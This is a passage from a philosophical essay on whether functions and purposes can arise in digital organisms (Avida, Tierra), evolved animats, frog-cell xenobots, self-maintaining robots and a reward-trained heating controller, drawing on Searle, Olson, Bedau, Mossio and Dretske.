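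EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The experimenters then ran another 50 populations that were rewarded only for EQU, and it evolved in none of them, although they tried out more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The simpler operations had evidently served as stepping stones. No particular one was essential, however, because in 36 further environments, which each left one or two of the simpler operations unrewarded, EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations and at least once in every environment. Discover (2005) reported that when a later version of the experiment limited the supply of numbers to process, several kinds of organism lived side by side and every population evolved EQU.

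To find out which instructions EQU needed, Lenski and colleagues took the first organism in one population that could perform it and replaced its 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. The organism lost EQU in 35 cases. Of the instructions replaced in those cases, 22 were also needed for simpler operations and three for copying. Across all 23 successful populations, the number of instructions that EQU needed ranged from 17 to 43. The figure of 17 was too low because some of that organism's instructions could substitute for each other when only one was missing.

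### What an instruction is for

In the population studied most closely, the mutation that first produced EQU changed a single instruction. Performing EQU multiplied the organism's processor time by 32, but the mutation also removed its ability to perform a simpler operation, AND, which had multiplied that time by 4. The organism therefore received about eight times as much processor time as its parent. Its descendants took over the population, and they have the changed instruction because earlier organisms that had it performed EQU. On the selected-effects theory, the instruction's function is to help perform EQU.

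According to the theory, the instruction has no function in the first organism that had it, just as with a prototype. If a later organism inherits the instruction intact but has an error in one of the other 34, it can't perform EQU. The instruction's function is still to help perform EQU, just as a stopped heart's function is still to pump.

Replacing instructions one at a time shows what each contributes now, which is its causal role, but not why it spread. Of the 111 steps by which this lineage came to perform EQU, 48 made no difference to fitness when they happened, so those changes at first spread only by chance or alongside useful ones. The step just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had exactly that genome. But when the experimenters reversed this mutation in the first organism to perform EQU,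 it could no longer perform EQU. Selection had kept the harmful mutation because EQU depended on it.

Complete records make it possible to test such histories. Bedau, in *Artificial Life*, describes a method for detecting adaptations without knowing what they are for. Researchers run a second version of the system, called a "neutral shadow", that is similar in every relevant way except that none of its traits affects survival. If a trait in the original persists much longer than traits do in the shadow, selection must be responsible. The method can mistake a useless trait for an adaptation if the trait persists because it is genetically linked to a useful one. But the difference in persistence would exist whether or not anyone ran the comparison.

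### Copying needs no reward

Organisms evolved EQU because the experimenters chose to reward it. Copying needs no such reward, because an instruction that helps an organism copy itself gets copied too, and it spreads for that reason alone. In the 50 populations where only EQU was rewarded, no organism ever performed it, so none received a reward. These populations still evolved, and the main thing selection could favour was efficient copying.

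The clearest unrewarded functions come from Tierra, a system the ecologist Thomas Ray built before Avida existed. Fitness in Tierra depends only on how fast organisms copy themselves compared with others, whereas Avida also rewards set tasks (Barton and Zuidema 2003, *Evolution*). Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Once its descendants had filled most of a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, Tierra began removing organisms to make space, usually the older ones and those that made more errors.

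Within a few million executed instructions, parasites appeared. A Tierran program finds its own parts by searching for patterns. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying procedure, and 1110 marks the end of the program. A one-bit mutation could turn the first pattern into the second. The program would then measure itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80 and copy only those 45, leaving out the copying procedure.

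The resulting short offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra lets organisms run, though not overwrite, one another's code. When the offspring called for a copying procedure, the search went past the end of its own code and found a neighbour's. The offspring reproduced using that procedure, and did so faster because it was short.

The instructions that make this call are the same in the parasite as in the ancestor. In the ancestor they reached the organism's own copying procedure, but in a parasite they can only reach another organism's. Later parasites exist because earlier parasites' calls reached a host. On the selected-effects theory, the unchanged call has therefore acquired the function of using a host's code, much as a basset hound's ears acquired the function of pleasing buyers.

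Hosts then evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could get around it. Other organisms, which Ray called hyper-parasites, drove the parasites to extinction. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor went on to produce hyper-parasites.

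Ray influenced what could evolve by letting organisms run each other's code and by setting how processor time depended on size. Someone who digs a pond also decides what sort of animal can live in it, but the digger's attitude is not what makes a fish's gills for breathing. Ray did not measure or reward parasitism. The code that captures parasites spread because it captured them, and this would have been true even if he had never looked at the results.

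### Did the experimenters put the functions there?

EQU's function is more open to the objection that people supplied it. O'Neill (2003) reports in *Digital Evolution* that Adami drew what he called a one-to-one analogy between organisms that compute to gain processor time and microbes that live off chemical reactions. But sugar contains energy whatever anyone decides, whereas EQU brings processor time only because somebody wrote the number 32 in a table. In the same article, the biologist Francisco Ayala objected more broadly that "Computers can give you only what you put in".

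The experimenters supplied a reward but none of the 23 solutions. The organisms' success also did not depend on anybody continuing to want it. They resemble sheepdogs in this respect, but people are less involved in Avida than in selective breeding. Breeders have to look at their dogs and choose between them, whereas nobody needs to look at a digital organism once the reward table exists. If the laboratory forgot about an experiment and left it running, correct answers would still bring processor time, and the instructions that produced them would keep spreading for that reason.

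Selection can even favour something the experimenter is trying to prevent. Ofria once tried to stop his organisms from adapting by running each new mutant through a separate test and killing it if the mutation was beneficial. They kept adapting, because some had evolved to do no calculations when given the numbers he used in the test, so they seemed no better than their parents. On the selected-effects theory, the function of this response was to get through the test, even though Ofria didn't want them to.

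Still, EQU would never have evolved in those populations if people had not chosen to reward it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that functions can arise in computers without human purposes behind them, and Tierra's parasites are better evidence. But the experiment is a real case like that of the imaginary goats that worshippers bred for loud hearts.

### Zeros, ones and voltages

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) gives a reason to doubt that digital organisms exist unless somebody interprets a machine as containing them. On the standard definition, a thing is a digital computer if we can assign 0s and 1s to its states in a way that fits a program. Nothing about a voltage makes it a 0 or a 1. Searle remarks that, on this definition, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the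 same form as the program.

Searle thinks a stricter definition of computation, one that required the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks this would not solve the deeper problem that a physical state is computational only relative to someone who assigns it that role, just as an object is a screwdriver only relative to people. If he is right, an Avida instruction exists only under an interpretation, and so does any purpose it has.

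He is right about the name of the operation. Suppose we call every 1 in the computer a 0 and every 0 a 1, without changing the machine. The inputs in the example become 0011 and 0101, and the output becomes 0110. The organism now gives a 1 where its inputs differ, which is the operation XOR. Nothing in the hardware makes one labelling correct, so the physical facts do not settle whether the organism performs EQU or XOR.

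But relabelling does not change which patterns of charge in the computer's memory led to more patterns like them. Someone who used the new labels would find the same 35 instructions necessary and see the same lineage take over the population. We can describe the function without either label, as producing certain voltages in response to certain others. Copying doesn't need to be redescribed, because the same things count as duplicates under both labellings.

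If an experimenter replaces one of the 35 instructions, the organism loses its extra processor time and leaves fewer copies. The wall has no comparable structure. Its match with WordStar exists only in someone's description, so nobody can alter the molecules that supposedly hold one instruction and predict what the wall will do differently.

Searle allows that we could discover patterns in nature that have the form of a program, but he claims that such a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material that realises it. Selection requires only that some arrangements of the material produce more arrangements like themselves, so it needs no extra powers.

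What makes two arrangements alike can be complicated. A computer may hold an instruction as charge in a chip and later as a magnetised spot on a disk. The two are physically very different, but they are connected because the charge produced the spot, which can produce the charge again. A retrovirus likewise carries its genes as RNA and then as DNA, and no one concludes from this that its genes exist only in the minds of observers.

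According to Bedau, Stevan Harnad and Howard Pattee object that a program can only simulate living things, and that confusing a simulation with the real thing is a category mistake, since a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet. Bedau replies that a running program is a physical process that consumes physical resources, and that Tierra does not imitate any particular ecosystem. He argues that its programs really do evolve by natural selection, whether or not anyone regards them as doing so. Pennock agrees, telling Discover that "Avida is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it."

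Evolution in Avida seems to be real evolution rather than a simulation of it. A simulated hurricane lacks the wind and rain that are essential to a hurricane, but natural selection needs only copying, variation and differences in success, and all three occur inside the computer. The same isn't true of every program that biologists use to study evolution. Ray points out that in most evolutionary simulations, the genomes are lists that the simulator copies according to rules its author wrote, and the lists have no part in copying themselves. An Avida organism relies on the software to carry out its instructions, but those instructions determine whether, and how fast, it gets copied.

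### What kind of object is it?

If digital organisms exist, it should be possible to say what they are. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, argues that people who claim to have created life in a computer have not thought enough about this. He considers four answers and finds difficulties in all of them.

A digital organism can't be a pattern of information, because living things grow and die and a pattern never changes. A program is a pattern of this kind. If somebody corrupts a file, that copy of the program changes, but the program itself stays the same. If a digital organism is instead an event or process, such as the electrical activity inside the machine, then an elephant's metabolism would be just as good a candidate for being alive. There would be two living elephants wherever we thought there was one, the five-ton animal and the process going on in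 it.

Some enthusiasts speak as if the organisms inhabited a world with its own laws of nature, which Olson compares to thinking that Tolkien created a planet when he wrote *The Hobbit*. A computer model is usually far more detailed than a novel, but adding detail to a description does not make it true of anything.

The remaining possibility is that a digital organism is a material object made of the computer's metal and silicon. Olson finds this the most defensible answer, and calls it bold but not obviously absurd. Such an organism would be a spidery thing with a mass and a size. When the program stopped, it would die and leave "a wiry corpse".

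His argument is about whether digital organisms are alive, and an instruction can have a function without being alive. But the argument does limit what could have that function. Only something with a past and with effects can have a function that comes from selection, so a timeless pattern or a character in a fictional world cannot.

A piece of silicon has a past and has effects, but it is not a descendant of the silicon next to it. When an organism copies itself, only the electrical state of the memory chip changes, so the function seems to belong to that state. Under the theory, states of other things already have functions, such as the pattern on a cuttlefish's skin. An organism would then be something like a wave, which crosses a lake without carrying the water along.

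This answer commits us to less than Olson's wiry creature does, because it requires only that certain states of a computer's memory have functions, whether or not those states make up a living thing.

### Is copying good for the organism?

Bedau makes a larger claim about the agents in artificial life models, a class that includes Tierra and Avida. He writes that because their actions have direct consequences for their "well being", their output has a meaning that does not depend on human interpretation. If this were true, digital organisms would have something at stake, unlike the torpedo in Jonas's account.

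An Avida organism's success in copying itself is a doubtful sign of well-being. The organism does not have to repair itself or find food to stay in existence, because its code remains in memory until another organism's offspring overwrites it. Reproducing does not protect it from this, and its own offspring may even overwrite it. The extra processor time it gets for EQU makes its program run faster but does not preserve it. On an organisational account, the copying instructions would therefore have little claim to a function, since they do nothing to maintain the organism they are in.

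Pennock nearly granted the point when he listed the marks of life that Avida had already reproduced. He said of metabolism, "Maybe not quite yet, but getting pretty close."

Bedau, who ties goals to value, has tried to study value objectively by observing how traits respond to selection. In *What's in a (natural) valuation?*, Suárez Pascal accepts the link between purpose and value but thinks Bedau is wrong to treat certain recurring histories as enough to supply value. Digital organisms make this criticism easier to see, because selection explains why their instructions are there and what counts as a failure of those instructions, but does not show that anything is good or bad for the organism.

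These organisms do not have much in the way of goals either. A thermostat turns on the heat when a room is cold, but an Avida organism that has miscopied an instruction does not ordinarily detect or correct the error, and goes on to the next instruction. Its parts have functions, but it is hard to point to any state that the whole organism pursues.

### Two animats with the same score

Programs that evolve to act on their surroundings are better candidates for having goals. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) discusses simulated creatures, called animats, that live in a small grid where blocks fall one at a time. An animat can move left or right, and it does well by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide. Its brain has at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors, and four hidden elements between them. Fifty populations evolved for 60,000 generations,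 and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake.

She compares two of these perfect performers. In one, signals pass only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also send signals to each other. Both do everything the experimenters selected for, so an observer would be equally inclined to say that either was trying to catch the small blocks.

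Albantakis thinks such talk describes the goal the experimenters built into the world and may not describe the animat itself. Finding that its brain carries information about the blocks does not help, because an investigator has to choose which features of the world to look for. Her criterion is whether the brain forms a single thing from its own point of view. She tests this using integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. A system passes if each part both affects and is affected by the rest, so that any way of cutting it in two loses information about its past and future states. Φ is the theory's measure of the smallest such loss.

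In the animat whose signals only go forwards, Φ is zero because at least one part is unaffected by the others. The other animat has two interconnected elements with a Φ above zero. Albantakis concludes that only this second animat contains an entity with causal borders of its own. She does not claim that it has goals, and says it is still a long way from animats to agents with intrinsic goals. On her view, having such borders is necessary for having intrinsic goals, and the first animat lacks them.

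The criterion rests on the large assumption that a goal can belong to a system only if there is something it is to be that system, and that Φ can be used to determine when there is. Someone who thinks of goals as states that a system tends to restore has no reason to accept this. Albantakis herself says that, with enough elements, a network without feedback could in principle solve any task. If so, two systems could evolve through the same kind of selection to behave identically in every situation, yet only one could have goals by this criterion. That is either an important discovery or a sign that the theory measures something other than whether a system can have goals.

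The test is also easy to pass. The second animat passes with only two elements that affect each other, and many computer chips store each bit in a circuit of two gates connected in the same way. This does not refute the theory, but it shows that much more would be needed to get from Φ to a goal.

Her own account also raises a doubt about the example. She insists that information makes a difference only if some physical mechanism embodies it. But both animats ran as software on the same chips, and the two interconnected elements were not two connected components in the computer. If Φ belongs to physical mechanisms, the contrast holds between two devices that somebody could build with these wiring diagrams, but it may not hold between the animats that actually evolved. The functions of their parts do not face this difficulty, because selection depends on which programs got copied, and the computer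 did copy some and discard the rest.

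## Xenobots: living cells assembled to a computer's design

The parts of a digital organism can have functions, but the organism does little to maintain itself. Living cells do so constantly, and since 2020 biologists and computer scientists have been using them to build small moving bodies called xenobots, after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, whose embryos supply the cells. According to SciTechDaily, Joshua Bongard, who co-led the work, called them "a new class of artifact: a living, programmable organism". If that is right, a xenobot has a task that its designers set and a body that it maintains whatever the designers want.

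### From a simulation to a dish of cells

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues began with simulated bodies made of small cubes, some of which contracted like muscle. An evolutionary algorithm scored each body by how far it travelled in ten seconds, deleted the slower ones and replaced them with altered copies of the faster ones. The team ran the algorithm 100 times from different random starting populations.

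The first designs did not work in practice. In simulation they bounded along with no part touching the ground for about half of each stride, which frog tissue in a dish cannot do. The team made the simulation more like water, randomised the timing of the contractions and evolved new designs. They kept designs that still moved when they scrambled the timing further, and rejected any that were more than half muscle or had notches too narrow to last in living tissue.

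To build the chosen design, the researchers collected stem cells from frog embryos, added cells that would become heart muscle, and carved the tissue with forceps and a fine hot wire. They also suppressed the cilia, the beating hairs on frog skin, so that only the muscle could move the body. The finished xenobots were under a millimetre long and could crawl for days or weeks without food.

The team built six xenobots to one design and filmed 27 runs of ten minutes each. The xenobots tended to move in the direction the simulation predicted. When they were turned upside down, they travelled much less far, as the simulated body did, so the movement depended on the design and not just on having muscle.

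The four target behaviours were locomotion, moving objects, carrying objects and group behaviour. Xenobots swept loose particles in a dish into piles, but only simulated ones evolved to discard particular objects. Carrying an object in a pouch also worked only in simulation. Pairs of xenobots collided, circled each other for a few turns and separated, as the simulation had predicted.

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues then replaced the particles with loose frog stem cells. They used simple spheres of about 3,000 cells, which swim using cilia. Twelve spheres placed among about 60,000 loose cells pushed some of the cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new swimming spheres within five days, and the experimenters moved these to a fresh dish with more loose cells. Without any spheres, the loose cells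 formed no offspring.

In four of five trials the spheres produced one generation, and in the fifth they produced two. The team therefore ran another evolutionary algorithm, scoring body shapes by the number of generations they achieved. It arrived at a C-shape, which Sam Kriegman described in a University of Vermont announcement as "not something a human engineer would come up with". Real C-shaped xenobots produced two, three and four generations in three trials, the shortest of which ended because of a fungal infection. Their offspring were spheres, so they did not pass on the shape that improved their replication.

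### The designers' task and the cells' upkeep

The designers of the crawling xenobots wanted them to travel, and by that standard a xenobot on its back is a failure even if its cells are healthy. The cells also do things the designers never selected for, such as closing a wound on their own after experimenters cut a xenobot.

The task that designers give a xenobot can conflict with its survival. Xenobots live on yolk that their cells inherited from the egg, and the muscle they crawl with uses much more energy than other tissue. Kriegman and colleagues gave this as a reason for limiting the amount of muscle, since a xenobot with less muscle lives longer. Nothing in the experiments suggests that xenobots benefit from crawling.

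The experimenters and the cells both affect a xenobot's shape. The tissue keeps a notch that the experimenters carve if it is at least a tenth of a millimetre wide, but tends to close narrower ones. People therefore choose the form that the cells maintain, but not the width below which notches tend to close.

Some features of xenobots serve only their designers. Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021), in *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, gave xenobots a protein that records exposure to a particular wavelength of light. The record is useful to an experimenter, but the xenobot can live and swim just as well without anyone reading it.

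Under the selected-effects theory, the muscle has two functions. Frogs have heart muscle because its contractions pumped blood in their ancestors, so the muscle cells are for pumping, and they fail completely at this in a xenobot, which has no blood. But the design spread through the simulated population because bodies like it travelled far, so the arrangement of the cells is for travelling. The two functions are compatible because the cells and their arrangement have different histories. Neither function is to keep the xenobot alive.

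### How upkeep could give a part its function

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, base functions on how a system maintains itself. They start with things that exist only as long as they are active, such as a candle flame. The flame's heat vaporises wax, keeps the vapour hot enough to burn, and creates a draught that brings in oxygen and removes waste gases. The burning produces these effects and needs them to continue. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence "closure".

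Closure makes it reasonable to explain why something exists by what it does. The wick is still burning partly because burning produces heat. Closure also supplies a standard, since the flame must keep the vapour hot or go out, whether or not anybody wants it to burn. Mossio and colleagues conclude that the conditions a system needs to exist are the norms of its activity. They likewise define goals as states in which the system can go on existing, and reject the cybernetic view that any state a system restores after a disturbance counts as a goal.

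They do not think that the parts of a flame have functions, because a flame contributes to its own maintenance in only one way. A living cell contributes in many ways. Its membrane keeps the right concentrations of chemicals inside, while its DNA acts as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. On the organisational account, a part has a function if and only if

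1. it contributes to maintaining the organisation of a system,
2. that organisation produces and maintains the part, and
3. the system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all of these conditions. By pumping blood, it delivers nutrients, removes wastes and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity stable. The body grows the heart and keeps it alive, as it does many other organs that do different work. Oxygen is just as necessary, but the body does not make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional.

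A heart is diseased when the body still maintains it but it no longer makes its contribution properly. The standard is what this kind of body needs to stay alive. This would hold even if nobody valued the body's survival and the heart had no ancestors. Eyes are less essential, because a blind person can survive by finding other ways to get food and move about. But sight still has a function, since a sighted person's way of living depends on it.

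### Hurricanes and heart sounds

One objection is that closure is too common. Hurricanes have it, so on this view a hurricane has norms and goals, even though its parts have no functions. A critic has raised a related objection to an earlier theory of this kind by the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, arguing that it relies on a value judgement that persistence is good. Searle would agree. A hurricane will dissipate if it moves over cold water, but it does not follow that it ought to stay over warm water. Mossio and colleagues can reply that their standard still does not depend on observers. That seems right, though the standard is as modest as the one that selection provides.

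The requirement of differentiation is meant to exclude hurricanes from having parts with functions. But a mature hurricane has a ring of thunderstorms around its eye and a layer of air flowing outwards high above, and these help to sustain it in different ways. Treating them as one pattern would require a rule for counting patterns. It is more plausible that differentiation is a matter of degree, and that a hurricane has a little and a frog has a lot.

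Mossio and colleagues also allow parts to have secondary functions. The nose primarily warms and moistens air, but supporting glasses may also be one of its functions. The heart's noise may have the function of helping doctors make diagnoses, since these help keep the patient, and therefore the heart, alive. It is odd that the heart could gain a function because of medicine, but the noise would have this function because of what doctors do when they hear it, whereas the people in Searle's example merely admired the thumping.

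In other cases the theory seems to recognise too few functions. Reproductive organs do nothing to maintain the animal that has them. Mossio and colleagues accept that these organs have no function for the individual, and suggest that their function is to maintain a larger system made up of successive generations. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) applies the theory to such cases. This proposal helps little with the C-shaped xenobots, whose lines lasted at most four generations and depended on people to supply cells and fresh dishes.

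### A historical theory in disguise?

Mossio and colleagues say that functions depend on a system's current organisation, but critics suspect that the theory is really about the past. A heart exists now because it was beating a minute ago and a year ago, and its present beat helps to explain only why it will exist tomorrow. If a function has to explain why the part exists, the explanation is historical, although the history takes place within one life.

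Malfunction raises a similar problem. A stopped heart contributes nothing, so considered alone, it has no function that it is failing to perform. Mossio and colleagues avoid this by assigning functions to types of part within a class of systems. But something must determine which class a failing body belongs to. If descent determines this, the theory relies on ancestors after all. If the body's present organisation does, a patient on a heart-lung machine might belong to a new class, in which the heart has no function.

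The objection seems largely right, but it does not make functions depend on observers. The fact that a part has kept its own system going for a week is no more dependent on observers than the fact that its ancestors did so for a million years. But the difficulty about classes is serious for xenobots, which have no species of their own. We can say that a xenobot has gone wrong by comparing it with others built the same way or with itself the day before, but it is harder to say whether one that has settled into a new way of living is damaged or only different.

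### Does a xenobot need anything?

The skin of a xenobot contains several kinds of cell, including some that secrete mucus and some that regulate its salt balance. These cells hold the body together and close its wounds, and the body keeps them alive, so on the organisational account they have functions. The muscle in the crawling xenobots does not seem to have a function, since the body maintains it but gains nothing from its contractions.

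Healing is some evidence that a xenobot maintains itself as a whole and is not, as a critic could say, just a crowd of cells that each maintain themselves. When cells at the edge of a wound close it, cells far from the wound benefit too. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* (Pai, Pio-Lopez et al., 2025) compared spherical xenobots with frog embryos of the same age. It found at least 537 gene transcripts that were more abundant in the xenobots, a difference that their larger share of skin cells did not explain. Some were related to sensing sound, and in a test the xenobots changed how they moved in response to vibrations, while the embryos did not. These results show that the cells respond to being in a new kind of body, but cells could do that without forming a new individual, so healing is better evidence.

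Jonas tied purpose to need, and need to taking in matter from outside, but a xenobot does not eat. It lives on yolk, and when that runs out, usually within two weeks, it sheds cells and falls apart. Nobody doubts that early frog embryos, which also live on yolk, and some adult moths, which never eat, are alive and can be harmed, and the same is true of a xenobot. It needs its yolk and water of the right temperature and saltiness, but it can do almost nothing to get them.

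### The robot that looks for its charger

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock is almost the reverse of a xenobot. It finds its own energy, but that energy does little to preserve it. The robot needs charge to reach the dock and gets charge by reaching it, which is a kind of closed loop, but the loop maintains only the robot's activity. Recharging doesn't slow the wear on its wheels and motor, and probably speeds it up by keeping the robot running. If the robot fails to reach the dock, it stops, but someone can put it back months later and it will run again, whereas nobody can restart a xenobot that has fallen apart.

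Wandschneider (2025), in *Life as Self-Maintenance*, draws a similar contrast using Immanuel Kant's example of a watch. One wheel moves another but does not produce it, and the watch does not replace its missing parts. On the organisational account, the parts of the vacuum cleaner therefore have only the functions that people give them.

Suppose the robot could repair itself by taking a new wheel from a shelf whenever an old one wore out. The new wheel would be there partly because of what the robot did, and the robot could make the repair only because it had wheels. Engineers are already working on related machines. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* describes robots that move like inchworms and assemble more robots from a supply of modules.

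Assembling ready-made parts instead of making them is a poor reason to dismiss such machines. The xenobots' offspring also came from ready-made cells that people supplied, and human beings have to get vitamin C from food because they cannot make it. A better test is how much of the system depends on the system's own activity to continue existing. In the robot with the shelf, the wheels depend on it, but the arm that fits them and the computer that controls the arm do not. If a robot could renew all its parts, including those that do the repairs, being made of metal would be no reason, on the organisational account, to deny that those parts had functions.

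### Keeping a variable within bounds

A robot might have a purpose of its own without rebuilding itself if it had to keep some internal state within limits. Around 2000, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo evolved simulated robots that steered towards lights while keeping the activity of the units in their control networks within a set range. When a unit's activity left the range, its connections changed until the activity returned. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors. At first the robots turned away from the lights, but some eventually approached them again, although they had not experienced such a swap while evolving.

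These robots can register a disturbance and change their own behaviour until the disturbance is over, which xenobots do very little. Di Paolo argues that an organism needs this ability, which he calls adaptivity, as well as the ability to produce itself. Hverven and Netland (2021) explain in *Projection or encounter* that without adaptivity, an organism's purposes would not be apparent to the organism itself.

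But an experimenter chose the range, much as someone sets the temperature on a thermostat, and nothing bad happens to the robot if a unit stays outside it. An engineer could make the circuits melt whenever the robot got too hot. The robot would then have something to lose, but so does a vase that could fall off a table and break. An animal differs from both because its own activity has been producing what it stands to lose. Staying within bounds therefore seems not to be enough, unless the system can go on making itself only within those bounds.

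Xenobots with nerve cells might come closer to meeting both requirements. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, placed cells due to become neurons inside healing frog tissue. The neurons grew and became active, and these "neurobots" tended to move more, and in more complex ways, than xenobots without neurons. Each had a different network, and the team could not yet link particular neural activity to particular movements. A neurobot that learned to avoid harmful water would be more significant, because it would be acting to keep itself alive.

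### Can a designed thing have a purpose of its own?

Wandschneider follows Kant in distinguishing extrinsic purposiveness, which a maker puts into matter from outside, from intrinsic purposiveness, which arises in nature without an engineer. But he also describes intrinsic purposiveness as a relation between parts, in which each is both a means and an end for the others. A xenobot fits only the second description, because people arranged its parts but the parts maintain one another. A designed thing can therefore also have a purpose of its own.

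Someone could object that the designers took the upkeep from frogs rather than creating it. Michael Levin, the biologist on the team, similarly says in Tufts Now's *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021) that evolution has been programming the cells for millions of years, with a frog as the default result, and that people can recombine them into something else. So a xenobot shows that a designed thing can have a purpose of its own, but not that designers could produce such a purpose from materials that had none.

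On the organisational account, if chemists built a cell from simple molecules and it renewed its own membrane and proteins, its parts would have functions as soon as it began to maintain itself. The cell would die without supplies just as an evolved one would, and its need for them does not seem to depend on where it came from.

A designed thing can have a purpose of its own that its designers may not share. Kriegman and colleagues describe the xenobots' limited lifespan as a safety feature. They want a xenobot to fall apart after ten days, but its cells work to prevent this from the day the team assembles them.

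## An agent trained by reward: can a machine acquire a goal nobody gave it?

The crawling xenobots had a task that their designers chose and a way of maintaining themselves that their cells inherited from frogs. A machine that learns might acquire a goal that was neither chosen by its designers nor inherited. In reinforcement learning, engineers let a system try actions and send it a number, called a reward, after each one. The system becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. The engineers decide what to reward, but they often cannot foresee which behaviour will bring the most reward.

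Fred Dretske suggested to Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality but could not start out with it, and he thought learning made all the difference. His argument starts with the functions of a system's parts, not with goals.

### Parts that learning recruits

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguished two ways of explaining why a thing does what it does. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with his home thermostat, which turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68°F. The fall in temperature triggers the heater, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. To explain that, we have to mention how somebody wired the thermostat, which Dretske calls the structuring cause.

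In an animal that learns, no designer connects internal states to behavior. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at pellets while exploring, finds them palatable, and after a while the state makes it peck. The structuring cause of this connection is the state's correlation with red pellets. If the state had correlated with gravel instead, pecking would not have been rewarding and the connection would not have formed.

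Dretske says learning recruits the state because of what it indicates. In his sense, one thing indicates another only if, in the circumstances, it never occurs without the other, so indication cannot be false. But once the state controls pecking because it indicated red pellets, it has the function of indicating them, and it can fail, for instance when someone scatters red beads. Dretske thought such a state represents the presence of a pellet, and he counted such states as beliefs.

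The metal strip in a thermostat also indicates temperature, and that is why it controls the heater. But an engineer who knew how the strip bends had to connect it to the heater, so the strip has only the function the engineer assigned.

Dretske (1994), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, explains why he wanted functions that nobody assigns. He thought that to understand the mind we need something like a recipe for one, and a recipe for candy cannot list candy among its ingredients. A recipe for thought therefore cannot include anyone's interpretations, since that would be "like making candy out of candy". This rules out functions that an engineer assigns, because they depend on the engineer's thoughts, but it allows functions that come from learning, which do not.

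The other ingredient is indication, which an ordinary compass from a hardware shop already has. Its needle points north whether or not anyone reads it. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, presents the essay as an answer to Searle's Chinese room. Dretske grants that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding and asks what else is needed.

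### A heating controller that learns

Suppose that an engineer builds a heating controller that sets a house to 17, 19 or 21°C each night. It receives a reward of −1 if someone touches the dial during the night, and 0 if nobody does. It keeps a value for each temperature, starting at 0, and each morning it updates the value of the temperature it has just used:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value).

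On most nights it uses the temperature with the highest value, but one night in ten it picks at random to keep learning about the other temperatures.

If somebody touches the dial the first time the controller tries 17°C, the value of 17 falls from 0 to −0.1. A second touch lowers it to −0.19, and a night when nobody touches the dial then raises it to −0.171. The value keeps moving towards the average reward. If people touch the dial on 60 per cent of nights at 17°C, 10 per cent at 19 and 40 per cent at 21, the values tend to −0.6, −0.1 and −0.4, and the controller settles on 19.

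Nobody chose 19 degrees as the controller's setting, though somebody did choose the reward it was trained on. The engineer may never have seen the house, and the same controller would have settled on 17 in a household that liked cold bedrooms.

This controller does not yet fit Dretske's account, because it acts the same way whatever is happening around it. Suppose it also receives a signal from a light sensor in the hall, which an electrician installed for a burglar alarm, and keeps separate values for nights when the light is on and nights when it is off. The light is on when someone is up with a new baby. On those nights people touch the dial 70 per cent of the time at 19°C and 15 per cent at 21°C, so the controller comes to choose 21°C when the light is on.

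An engineer could have produced the same behaviour by writing a rule that sets the house to 21°C whenever the hall light is on. The signal would then have the function the engineer assigned to it, even if the engineer was wrong about the household and the light stayed on only when everyone was away. In the controller that learns, the signal affects the heating only because it did correlate with people being up and cold, regardless of what anyone believed about the light.

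It is less clear what the signal has the function of indicating. It might indicate that the light is on, that somebody is awake, or that somebody is likely to complain of the cold. These occurred together while the controller was learning, as flies and small dark moving things did for Dennett's frogs. So the function is somewhat vague, but that doesn't mean anyone assigned it.

Ludwig raises two relevant objections. One is that we can explain what people do without knowing anything about their distant past. If you became convinced that you had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain opening the window by saying that you wanted some air. On Dretske's account you could not have had that reason, because you would have had no time to learn. This case raises the same problem as the duplicate made by lightning, and the intuition is at least as strong here as it was for the heart.

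His other objection is that the function comes too late to explain anything. The signal has its function only once it controls the heating, so the function can't be why it came to do so. It came to control the heating because it used to go together with people being up. Ludwig seems to be right, and this is a serious problem for Dretske, who wanted to show that what a belief is about helps to explain what the believer does. But the objection does not affect the claim that learning gave the signal a function that nobody assigned.

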